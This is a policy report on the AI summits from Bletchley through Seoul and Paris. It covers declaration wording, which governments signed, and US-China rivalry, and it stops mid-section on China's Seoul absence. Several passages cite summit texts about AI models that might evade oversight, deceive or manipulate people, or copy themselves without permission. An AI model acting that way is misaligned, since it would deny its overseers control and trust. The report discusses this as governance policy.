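# From the Bletchley Declaration to the Paris summit: universal-benefit wording and the United States and UK refusal to sign

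## The AI summits and the kind of text they produce

The AI summits are intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence, held about once a year since 2023. Heads of government and ministers attend, along with AI company executives, researchers and campaign groups. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, convened the first at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced that South Korea and France would host the next summits. South Korea and the UK jointly ran the second, partly online, in May 2024. France held the third in Paris in February 2025, and India held the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Nolan (2026) noted in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that India's was the first in the Global South. Geneva is due to host the next in June 2027.

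Each summit has produced a declaration, a political text that governments agree to but that creates no legal duty. At Bletchley, the United States, China and 26 other countries, along with the EU, agreed that AI should be developed "for the good of all". Fifteen months later in Paris, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the UK declined to. A year after that, all three countries endorsed a declaration in New Delhi on sharing AI's benefits with humanity. The New Delhi endorsements are hard to reconcile with the view that a universalist consensus wore away as governments came to speak of AI as a race. How governments write these texts and what signing one means also count against that view.

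The summits' purpose has also changed, as their names show. The "AI Safety Summit" of 2023 became the "AI Action Summit" in Paris and the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi. Laura Caroli, then a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argued in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* that "action" meant the adoption of AI, and that the French hosts wanted to convey optimism rather than risk management. The shift had begun in Seoul, where, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, "innovation" and "inclusivity" were added to the agenda. The meetings also grew. The UK capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, while France brought together more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, which Caroli thought made consensus much harder to reach.

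| Summit | Dates | Hosts | Heading over the list of names | Names on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | UK | "Countries represented" | 28 countries and the EU |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and the UK | "Signatories" (ministers' statement) | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | "Signatory countries" | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
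| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 18–19 February 2026 | India | "Endorsing countries/international organizations" | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, with later additions |

### How governments write a declaration

The host government drafts the text, officials from other governments comment on successive versions, and each government then accepts or declines the result as a whole. Most of this happens in private. The best evidence of the process comes from the EU, because the European Commission seeks the member states' agreement before endorsing a text on the EU's behalf, and this produces written records.

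The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) sets out the EU's steps towards endorsing the Paris statement. On 19 November 2024 the Commission told the Council, where the member states' governments meet, that it intended to take part in the summit and endorse the resulting statements. On 2 December the Council authorised it to negotiate. National officials discussed drafts at three meetings in January 2025 and sent written comments, and the Commission submitted a final version on 4 February. Every delegation had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

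The names of the endorsing countries are the last thing added to a summit declaration. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which delegations received on 7 February, has "XX" in place of the number of participating countries and no list of signatories. A year later, the New Delhi text was complete nine days before the leaders met, but the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) still lists the endorsing countries as "A", "B" and "C". The final version adds the missing names and number and otherwise makes only small corrections of language.

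Negotiators sometimes change the wording late. In the Paris text of 7 February, participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", but in the published version they only take note of discussions in other international forums. That weaker sentence was already in a draft of 30 January, which the newsletter Transformer obtained and printed in *Leaked*, so negotiators seem to have gone back and forth on it in the last days before the summit.

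A government cannot sign only the parts of the finished text it agrees with. On the second day of the summit, AFP cited media reports that neither Britain nor the United States would sign the declaration "as it stands" (*World leaders seek elusive AI common ground at Paris summit*, Hürriyet Daily News). Governments can still voice reservations elsewhere. Italy voted for the EU's endorsement but told the other member states that it had too few details about the statement's main initiative, a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, and would decide later whether to join it. Italy appears on the published list of signatories without any qualification.

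### What a name on the list means

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of "countries represented", which sounds like a record of attendance. Sunak nonetheless told the summit that every nation there had "signed" the text, and in the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) the attending countries "agreed to" it. The choice of verb hardly mattered, since every country at the summit was on the list. Six months later, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* referred to the "signatories" of the statement that ministers issued in Seoul.

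More than 100 countries had participants at the Paris summit, but the final text, as published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, lists 58 "signatory countries", plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Many countries besides the United States and the UK therefore did not sign. However, the participants included companies, researchers and campaigners, so a country could have people in Paris without its government ever having to decide whether to sign.

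India's hosts used a third term. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists "endorsing" countries and organisations, which need not have signed anything at the summit. The day after the leaders met, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) still put the EU's endorsement in the future tense. The rest of this report uses "signatory" for all three terms because, when comparing summits, they all mean that a government or organisation has allowed its name to appear under the text.

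A country missing from a list of signatories has not necessarily refused to sign. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the ten countries that signed the leaders' text. China could not have been among them because, as CSIS reported, the hosts had invited it only to the ministers' meeting. Countries can also join after a summit, so any count of signatories needs a date. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit. For New Delhi, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations, the Indian embassy's list has 87 countries and two organisations, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* put the total above 90. The Indian government announced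 the later signatories in Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

### Legal status

None of these texts is legally binding. The EU treated the Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument", and the Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) classifies the New Delhi text the same way. The UK Parliament's guide to procedure describes texts of this kind as making political rather than legal commitments.

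The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, is now drafting a more exact account. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) presented a provisional definition in June 2026. It covers written agreements between states or international organisations that "as such" create no rights or obligations and have no other binding effects under international law. Whether an agreement is binding depends on what the participants jointly intended, not on its title, so a "memorandum of understanding" may turn out to be a treaty. A statement in the text that it is not legally binding is normally enough to establish their intention. Without one, a lawyer has to weigh the other evidence as a whole, including the circumstances in which the participants adopted the text.

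In New Delhi, governments described their guidelines and principles as "voluntary and non-binding". The Bletchley and Paris texts contain no such clause, but there is strong evidence that they are not binding either. In these texts governments "affirm" and "recognise", and neither text sets up a procedure for ratification or for settling disputes. The EU also approved the Paris text on the express understanding that it bound nobody. A footnote in the Council's version of the Paris statement limits it to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits.

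The words "as such" in the draft definition leave a little room for legal effects. Fife reported that some members of the drafting committee saw a possible use for non-binding agreements as evidence of how states interpret a treaty, and that such agreements can have binding effects under a participant's domestic law. Summit declarations may not meet the definition, however, because they may not count as agreements. The legal scholar Duncan Hollis, in guidelines available from the Council of Europe, reserves the word "agreement" for texts in which the participants commit themselves to some future behaviour. Long stretches of a summit declaration contain no such commitment. The opening sentence of the New Delhi declaration, for example, expresses a belief about when AI's promise "is best realized" and promises no action.

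### Universal-benefit wording

Universal-benefit wording means phrases in an official text to the effect that AI should serve everyone. These phrases sound alike but can express three quite different claims.

- **Governments should keep everyone safe from AI.** In the Bletchley Declaration "for the good of all" introduces a demand that people design, develop and use AI "in a manner that is safe".
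- **Everyone should receive AI's benefits.** This is the sense in New Delhi, where AI's promise depends on its benefits being "shared by humanity".
- **Everyone should have a say in AI.** In Paris the signatories wrote of a public interest "of all, for all and by all", and the last two words add participation to benefit.

The claims require different people to act. Safety for everyone depends mainly on the companies that build the most capable models and the few governments with authority over them. To spread the benefits, somebody has to supply money, computing power and training. Giving everyone a say would require the leading countries to listen to the rest, perhaps in a UN body, on matters they could otherwise settle alone. A government can consistently accept one of these claims and object to another. If it signs a text that is mostly about safety and refuses one mostly about access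 and governance, it has not necessarily changed its mind about whom AI should serve.

The distinction is not always clear. The Bletchley Declaration emphasizes safety, but it also has passages on helping developing countries build AI capacity and on an "inclusive global dialogue".

Governments were using this language well before Bletchley. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, agreed guidelines on AI centred on a pledge to benefit people and the planet. Public Finance Focus' *AI ‘must put people first’* (2019) described them as the first intergovernmental policy guidelines on AI. The first of the OECD's principles is "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being". The first Trump administration endorsed the principles, as HR Policy Association's *OECD Releases Recommendations for Responsible Stewardship of Artificial Intelligence* recorded, although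 the second refused to sign the Paris statement, which was also about inclusion, sustainability, people and the planet.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, followed on 23 November 2021 with its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* summarises the aim as making AI work "for the good of humanity", for individuals, societies and the environment. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cited this earlier agreement among all 193 UNESCO members to play down the Bletchley Declaration, which it called a jumble of "commonplace platitudes". The comparison is a little unfair, since the United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not return until 2023, but the criticism of the wording is sound. "For the good of all" was a stock phrase by November 2023,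 so its appearance in the Bletchley Declaration is weak evidence that governments had reached a new consensus.

### Race framing

Race framing means describing AI as a contest between countries that one side must win. It is narrower than talk of competition, because a president can compete for investment in data centres at home without thinking that another country's data centres are a defeat.

Real speeches often fall somewhere between the two. In 2024 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that France was in an AI "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance, according to CSIS. At the Paris summit Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, claimed a place for the EU in the global AI race and called its leadership "up for grabs", CSIS reported. Both remarks lean towards the idea that there can be only one winner, though neither quite implies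 it. France and the EU both signed the Paris statement that week, so a leader who talks about a race may well use universal-benefit wording too.

The declarations from Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi do not frame AI as a race. That framing appears in speeches and national strategies, which governments write for voters, investors and rivals. Comparing a 2023 declaration with a 2025 speech would exaggerate any change over time, because declarations and speeches sound very different even when they come from the same week.

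### Wording, signatories and commitments

For every text, we need to track which universal claims appear in it, who signed it, and what the signatories commit to do.

Commitments are the hardest to judge, but their verbs are a rough guide to how strong they are. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments "resolve" to do something four times, such as supporting an international network of research on the safety of the most advanced models. The word does not appear in the Paris or New Delhi texts. In New Delhi, governments "take note of" something six times, which means they acknowledge that it exists. Examples include a charter on access to AI resources and a playbook on workforce training. Even so, the Bletchley resolutions came without budgets, and the only deadline was a hope of meeting again in 2024.

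A declaration's signatories, commitments and universal wording can change independently. The United States, China and the UK all signed in 2023 and again in 2026, but the verbs suggest that the governments came back to a less demanding kind of text, so the signatures alone don't show that the disagreement in Paris had passed. Signatories and commitments may also affect each other, since a host who wants many signatories has a reason to ask for little. A government may refuse to sign because of a single paragraph about global governance, even when nobody objects to the text's universal phrases.

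## Bletchley, November 2023: the United States and China agree to "the good of all"

The British government published the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, the first day of its AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed it, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The signatories include the United States, China, the UK, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and three African countries, but not Russia. The British science department noted in a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that the signatories represented most of the world's population and economy. But they made up only about one in seven UN members, and the UK had chosen whom to invite.

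### What governments promised to everyone

The universal phrase appears four times, in slightly different forms, in the UK government's published text of the declaration. The governments apply it to something different each time.

| Phrase | Verb | What governments apply it to |
|---|---|---|
| "for the good of all" | "affirm" | Designing, developing, deploying and using AI safely |
| "for good and for all" | "affirm" | Using AI's opportunities, for example in health, education, food security and clean energy |
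| "supports the good of all" | "resolve" | Working together on AI through existing international bodies |
| "for good and for all" | "resolve" | Continuing research on frontier AI safety, so that people can benefit from the technology |

Only the second use is directly about spreading AI's benefits, and it affirms a need without saying who should meet it. In a later and even weaker passage, governments "welcome" policies that "could help" developing countries build up their AI capacity. The resolutions are about cooperation and safety research. The signatories therefore committed themselves mainly to safety, and much less to sharing AI's benefits or giving everyone a say.

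Some funding for the benefits accompanied the declaration. One of the summit's five objectives was to show how safe development would let people use AI "for good globally". Under that heading, the science department told Parliament that the UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others were launching an £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa. The other sums it listed there were for Britain: £100 million for AI in the life sciences, £118 million for AI skills and a £32 million philanthropic partnership for UK Biobank, a medical research database.

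### Frontier AI and the limits of the commitments

The declaration is most specific about frontier AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", together with some narrower systems that could cause harm. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". People might misuse a model, especially in cybersecurity or biotechnology, or a model might act in ways its makers did not intend and could not control. The governments admit that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict.

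The governments affirm that the companies building the models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for testing and evaluating them, and "encourage" these companies to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities. The governments' own agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop national policies to deal with them.

The language about danger became milder during the negotiations. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, quoted a draft of 16 October that had gone to the countries attending. The word "dangerous" describes AI capabilities in four of the passages they quoted but does not appear in the final text. The draft's warning about systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" became "unintended issues of control relating to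 alignment with human intent", a phrase that a non-specialist could easily overlook. Both versions mention "catastrophic" harm.

The universal phrase changed less, from "for the common good" in the draft to "for the good of all" in the final text, though the verb that followed went from "must" to "should". A version of the phrase was in the draft two weeks before the summit, so it was probably not a last-minute concession to China or developing countries. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, a week before the ministers met.

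Signing committed governments to very little. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" appears five times in the declaration, and "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" appears twice. On frontier risks, for instance, governments resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The qualification applies only to acting, which could demand much more of governments than identifying or understanding a risk.

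These clauses were useful because the signatories regulated AI differently and meant to continue doing so. The EU wanted any common approach to fit its own AI legislation, Milligan and Deutsch reported. The United States relied on voluntary promises from companies and a new executive order that required them to report their safety measures. In *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the legal scholar Li Zonghui explained that China lets companies commercialise AI first and adds rules when it needs them. Firmer obligations would have required at least one of these governments to change its approach.

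### How China came to attend

China's invitation caused a row in Britain. Sunak defended it a week before the summit in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), arguing that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. Liz Truss, the previous prime minister, had asked him to withdraw it. "No reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit, Truss wrote, according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. The Independent reported that Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, had said the government's stance on China "smells of appeasement". Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) was more sympathetic, arguing that the summit could help the UK assert itself in AI governance if it handled China delicately. Truss's objection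 would have been stronger if the declaration had contained commitments that China could break.

The government responded by including China but limiting its part. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said on the first day that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" sessions where like-minded countries were working together. On the second day Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of senior representatives. Britain did not list China among the participants, and no Chinese delegate appeared in the group photograph. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reported that the Chinese science ministry later said its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended. The British government would not comment. Reuters suggested that Britain may have wanted to present a united front, or may have been following protocol, since Wu was junior to the others in the room.

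The smaller meeting produced the summit's firmest commitment, and China was not part of it. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and the leading AI companies agreed to work together on testing new models before and after their release. The governments planned to build their own testing capacity, develop shared methods and pass results to other countries where it was safe. The Chinese ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed. India, Brazil and the declaration's African signatories are not on the list of countries that agreed either.

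The testing statement uses none of the declaration's phrases about the good of "all". The governments behind it planned to work with others that had "aligned interests". So at Bletchley the universal wording went into the text that nearly anybody could accept, and a group of allies and partners agreed to the more demanding text. Even the more demanding text was vague; Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) found a "surprising unity of purpose" at the summit but noted that nobody had made clear which models the tests would cover, or when.

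China did join one practical project. All the countries at the summit welcomed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Sunak announced that each had committed to nominate experts for it. Governments that would not test models together were willing to use the same evidence about them. According to the UK government, participants also raised more ambitious safety policies and agreed to discuss them again at the summits in South Korea and France.

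### Two ideas of AI for everyone

Wu and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, shared the stage at the opening session. Their speeches show how differently two governments could understand the same phrase.

Wu said that every country, large or small, had "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to the official translation that Coulter and Sandle reported for Reuters. He also called for countries to share knowledge about AI and make the technology available to the public on open-source terms. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that the Chinese delegation wanted developing countries to have more say in global AI governance and wanted AI to "better benefit mankind". The delegation also used the summit to promote the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals that Beijing had launched on 18 October.

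In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo described the dangers of the most advanced models and announced an American AI Safety Institute to develop standards and test models. It would work with a similar British institute, the beginning of what became an international network. She said that countries had to look for shared solutions "even as nations compete vigorously". She also said that every country had to help keep dangerous AI out of "the wrong hands". This is hard to reconcile with Wu's call to give the technology away, at least for the most capable models.

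Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, came closer to the idea of shared benefits. In a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November, she said leaders had a moral duty to ensure "that everyone is able to enjoy [AI's] benefits" (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She also wanted a wider definition of safety than the summit's, one that covered the "full spectrum of AI risk", including a faulty algorithm that cuts off an old man's health insurance and a biased facial recognition system that puts an innocent father in prison.

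But Harris's vision for global AI governance centred on the United States. She intended US domestic policies to "serve as a model for global policy" and promised to work with "our allies and partners" on international rules, although she also mentioned the UN and the Global South. At Bletchley the next day, in *Remarks by Vice President Harris in Press Gaggle* (2023), she described part of the American effort as building global support for the US perspective on AI. She did not mention China in either appearance.

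"For the good of all" was general enough that Wu could take it as support for equal access and Harris as support for American leadership in managing risks, without either government having to accept the other's reading.

### The rivalry was older than the declaration

Governments were already treating AI as a contest before they agreed at Bletchley that it was for everyone, so the refusals in Paris are hard to read as the end of a consensus. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 7 October 2022, more than a year before Bletchley. Henshall (2023) pointed out in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* that China had set itself the goal in 2017 of becoming a global leader in AI by 2030.

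Washington tightened the chip controls on 17 October 2023, one day after the date on the draft declaration and 15 days before the summit opened. The new rules, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), worked in several ways:

- **Chip performance.** The original rules restricted chips above a certain level of performance. The update added a limit on "performance density", to stop manufacturers from designing chips that got around the first limit.
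- **Foreign subsidiaries.** Exporters now needed a licence to sell controlled chips to any company with its headquarters in China, wherever in the world the company took delivery.
- **Manufacturing equipment.** The United States restricted more types of the machinery that China would need to make such chips itself.

The bureau justified the rules by citing AI's military uses, such as faster and more accurate decision-making, and its use in surveillance that violates human rights. It described the restricted chips as "critical for military advantage". Only one side can have a military advantage over its rival, though the bureau did not call AI a race. Raimondo, who introduced the rules, said they would "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions". The chip rule took effect on 16 November, two weeks after she and Wu appeared together at Bletchley.

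China's foreign ministry accused the United States of violating the principles of competition and a market economy. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Henshall that Wu's line about every country's right to develop AI alluded to the chip controls. If Drexel is right, the universal language was part of the dispute, since a country that cannot buy the best chips has an interest in saying that AI belongs to everyone.

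Drexel did not think the summit had changed much. He said "you really miss the forest for the trees" if you think the two countries were coming together, when the United States had declared "something close to economic war on China". American diplomats complained to him that China tends to put its wider contest with the United States ahead of common concerns such as climate change. He also thought that if China's leaders decided they could not keep up because of the chip controls, they might push for strict international safety rules to slow the Americans down.

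Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, disagreed that rivalry ruled out cooperation. He pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported despite their poor relations. Raimondo had made a similar comparison in her speech. The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate, but not how much the United States and China agreed to at Bletchley. Unlike the declaration, the 1968 treaty is legally binding and requires most of its parties to accept inspections.

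Some evidence suggests that Chinese concern about safety was genuine, at least among scientists. Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, had co-written a paper on 26 October that called for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Fortune (2023) noted that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures than those in the declaration. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview with Sunak's representative for the summit, mentions "surprising commonalities" in Chinese views on AI safety. Drexel suspected that the academics had cleared their paper with officials, which could mean either that the government shared their worries or that it saw some advantage in appearing to.

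Both governments most likely saw a real but narrow common interest in avoiding a catastrophe, one that did not extend to chips or to the joint testing of models. Rivalry alone cannot explain the American refusal in Paris, because it was already strong when the United States signed at Bletchley. A harsher rivalry could still have made later agreements more difficult.

### What each government gained

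The declaration required nothing of the United States beyond what the Biden administration had announced that week in its executive order, and it helped present American policy as the model for other countries. The testing agreement gave Washington a way to work with its allies on testing, the part it cared about most.

China gained a place among the governments that were deciding how to talk about AI risk. Chinese experts told Global Times that the declaration meant a future model for dealing with those risks was taking shape "with China's participation". Li, the legal scholar, thought China could speak there for the Global South and offer an alternative to the Western approach. The newspaper was more critical of the sessions for "like-minded" countries. One of its experts, Qin An, called these countries a "small circle" that the United States had formed against China.

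Sunak's government had the most visible success. Sunak told the summit that those who had opposed inviting China or said it would never agree "were wrong". The science department claimed that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety", a role that counted for less when the UK declined to sign in Paris. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* agreed that the summit had gone well for him, but judged that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" the UK's ambitions to lead.

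In the South China Morning Post's *AI deal shows China and US can work together*, Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre called the agreement "very significant" because the two largest technology powers had both signed it. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about extreme risks from AI, also liked the list of signatories. In a comment on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, the reader hoped for later agreements "with teeth".

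Before the summit opened, the Institute for Government (2023) reported criticism of its narrow guest list and "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". Campaign groups that attended urged governments to prioritize regulating "well established harms" to people's rights and daily lives, according to Axios. The declaration has a paragraph on bias, privacy and human rights, issues the governments call "critically important", but the agenda they set for themselves is about frontier AI.

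The summit may have had its most lasting effect inside China. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, found that China's leaders had repeatedly praised Bletchley, and that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent a loss of human control over AI. After the summit, a group of Chinese policy experts with international connections began creating the China AI Safety and Development Association to discuss frontier risks with foreign counterparts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw promise in the association for global governance, although AI safety still ranked below economic growth among China's priorities.

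## Seoul and the United Nations, 2024: the same words, different signatories

Six months after Bletchley, South Korea and the UK held the second AI summit in two parts. Heads of government met by video on 21 May 2024, ministers met in Seoul the next day, and each meeting produced its own text. The ministers' text repeated the Bletchley phrase "for the good of all". China, which had signed at Bletchley, took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their text. This was the first split among the Bletchley signatories, almost nine months before the Paris summit.

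At the UN, the same governments agreed much more easily. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI led by the United States, and in July it adopted another led by China. Each country sponsored the other's resolution. In September the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on digital technology with a chapter on AI.

| Text | Date in 2024 | Universal-benefit wording | Supporters | China | United States and UK |
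|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led UN resolution | 21 March | "for the benefit of all" | 123 sponsors; no vote | Sponsored | Sponsored |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May | None in the declaration; "shared equitably around the globe" in its annex | 10 countries and the EU | Not invited | Signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | "for the good of all" (twice), "for the benefit of all" | 27 countries and the EU | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
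| China-led UN resolution | 1 July | "for good for all" | More than 140 sponsors; no vote | Sponsored | Sponsored |
| Global Digital Compact | 22 September | "for the benefit of humanity" | No vote | Accepted | Accepted |

### The leaders' declaration

Ten countries signed the Seoul Declaration with the EU: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. The declaration, which the Australian Department of Industry published with its annex, never says that AI should be for all. It comes closest when it recognises that "all states will be affected by the benefits and risks of AI" and promises to include a wide range of people in discussions about governing AI.

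The leaders also call for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values", which the Bletchley Declaration does not mention. The British hosts could hardly have asked for that wording when the signatories included China and Saudi Arabia, but the smaller group in Seoul could include it easily.

The annex, called the Seoul Statement of Intent, is about cooperation between AI safety institutes, the first of which were American and British. It builds on the testing agreement that ten countries and the EU had reached at Bletchley without China. The leaders wanted their institutes to share information about models, monitor incidents and perhaps create tests together. CSIS reported that Japan, South Korea and Canada had by then announced their own institutes, and the EU planned to use its new AI Office for the same purpose.

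In the annex, the leaders described universal benefit as an indirect result of international coordination, which would advance the science of AI safety so that "ultimately" AI's benefits would be "shared equitably around the globe". They did not explain how safety research would lead to a fairer distribution of benefits.

The next day, ministers from all ten countries and the EU signed a statement that uses the phrase "the good of all" twice, so it would be wrong to conclude that these governments had lost interest in the idea. The ten leaders were probably writing mainly about work among themselves, while the ministers needed wording for a larger and more varied group.

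### The ministers' statement

The 27 countries that signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) include India, Indonesia, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The ministers drop the reference to democratic values and refer instead to "our shared values", without listing them.

The statement contains all three of the universal claims that governments make about AI. "For the good of all" describes the safe use of AI and appears twice, each time after the words "safe, secure and trustworthy". *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a legal analysis published for the American Society of International Law, traces those words to President Biden's executive order. "For the benefit of all" refers to what AI could do for human rights,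 social safety nets and protection from disasters. The ministers also encourage developing countries to take part in discussions about AI, which gives more people a say.

The ministers back these phrases with modest promises. They are "committed to promoting AI education" and intend to work together on inclusive development, but they specify no funding or dates for either. They "resolve" only to work together on future scientific reports on AI risk.

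### The promise to propose thresholds

The statement's most specific promise is about thresholds for severe risk. Such a threshold is the point at which an AI model's capabilities would make it severely dangerous "absent appropriate mitigations". A developer might therefore still be able to release a model that crossed the threshold, if its safeguards were good enough.

The ministers describe two kinds of capability that could pose such a risk:

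- **Weapons.** A model might give meaningful help to people outside government who want to make, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons.
- **Evading human oversight.** A model might get around its safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without human permission.

The ministers were much blunter about the second danger than governments had been at Bletchley, where the declaration mentioned only "unintended issues of control". They wrote that a model could have a "propensity" to evade oversight, meaning a tendency as well as an ability.

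The ministers were more cautious about what they would do. They wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society on identifying the thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. Such proposals would be far from rules, and the ministers did not commit to producing them. They also did not specify what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

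The UK government's announcement sounded firmer than the ministers' text. It said that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds", and Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, expected an "internationally recognised" threshold. The ministers' text uses neither phrase. A country could have complied with it by circulating its own ideas about where the danger begins.

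The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* found that the summit's results lacked clear regulatory targets and criteria for assessing safety. Still, the ministers had named a deliverable and a date, which most of the Bletchley resolutions did not. The Paris statement contains no thresholds.

In Seoul, sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Those that had not yet published a safety framework promised to do so before the French summit. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said that companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models" and that governments would work out where the risks became severe. Chinese industry was represented in the companies' agreement, although the Chinese government did not join the ministers'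 one.

### Who was missing

Brazil, Ireland and China were among the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, but they are not on the ministers' list. The list adds Mexico and New Zealand, for a total of 27 countries. New Zealand signed in Seoul five months before it joined the Bletchley Declaration.

Brazil and Ireland may simply not have taken part. Neither seems to have objected to the universal language, since both were among the first sponsors of the American resolution at the UN two months earlier. The EU's signature also covered Ireland indirectly.

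China's absence from the signatories is more significant because its officials attended. The British government stated that China had "participated in-person" and "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety". Landi reported that China was involved in the talks but did not sign. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) likewise reported that China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreements.

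China is not among the countries named in the ministerial statement's opening paragraph, or on the list of signatories that the British government released that day, although the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote that Chinese representatives signed the statement. The foundation counted officials from 28 countries at the meeting, which would fit the 27 signatories plus China, so it may have assumed that everyone present had signed.

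### Why China may have declined

The British government, Landi and MLex either note that China stayed out of the agreement or leave it off their lists, and none of them gives a reason. No known statement from Beijing gives one either, so its motives can only be inferred.

The wording on human rights is a poor explanation for why China did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement. Two months earlier, China had sponsored the American resolution at the UN, in which the General Assembly called on countries to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. The ministers in Seoul made no human rights demand as strong as that.

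China had more reason to object to how the summit worked. In their statement, the ministers aimed to put into practice the priorities that leaders had "discussed on day 1" at a meeting to which the hosts had not invited China. By signing, China would have endorsed an agenda set in its absence. Chinese commentators had already complained at Bletchley about a "small circle" of like-minded countries.

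The practical parts of the statement would also have affected China more than most countries. The ministers recognised an "increasing role" for governments in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". This had no practical effect on Kenya and Chile, which had no such models. China, the United States and the UK all had frontier developers, but the United States and the UK already had safety institutes for this work and had helped to shape the agenda.

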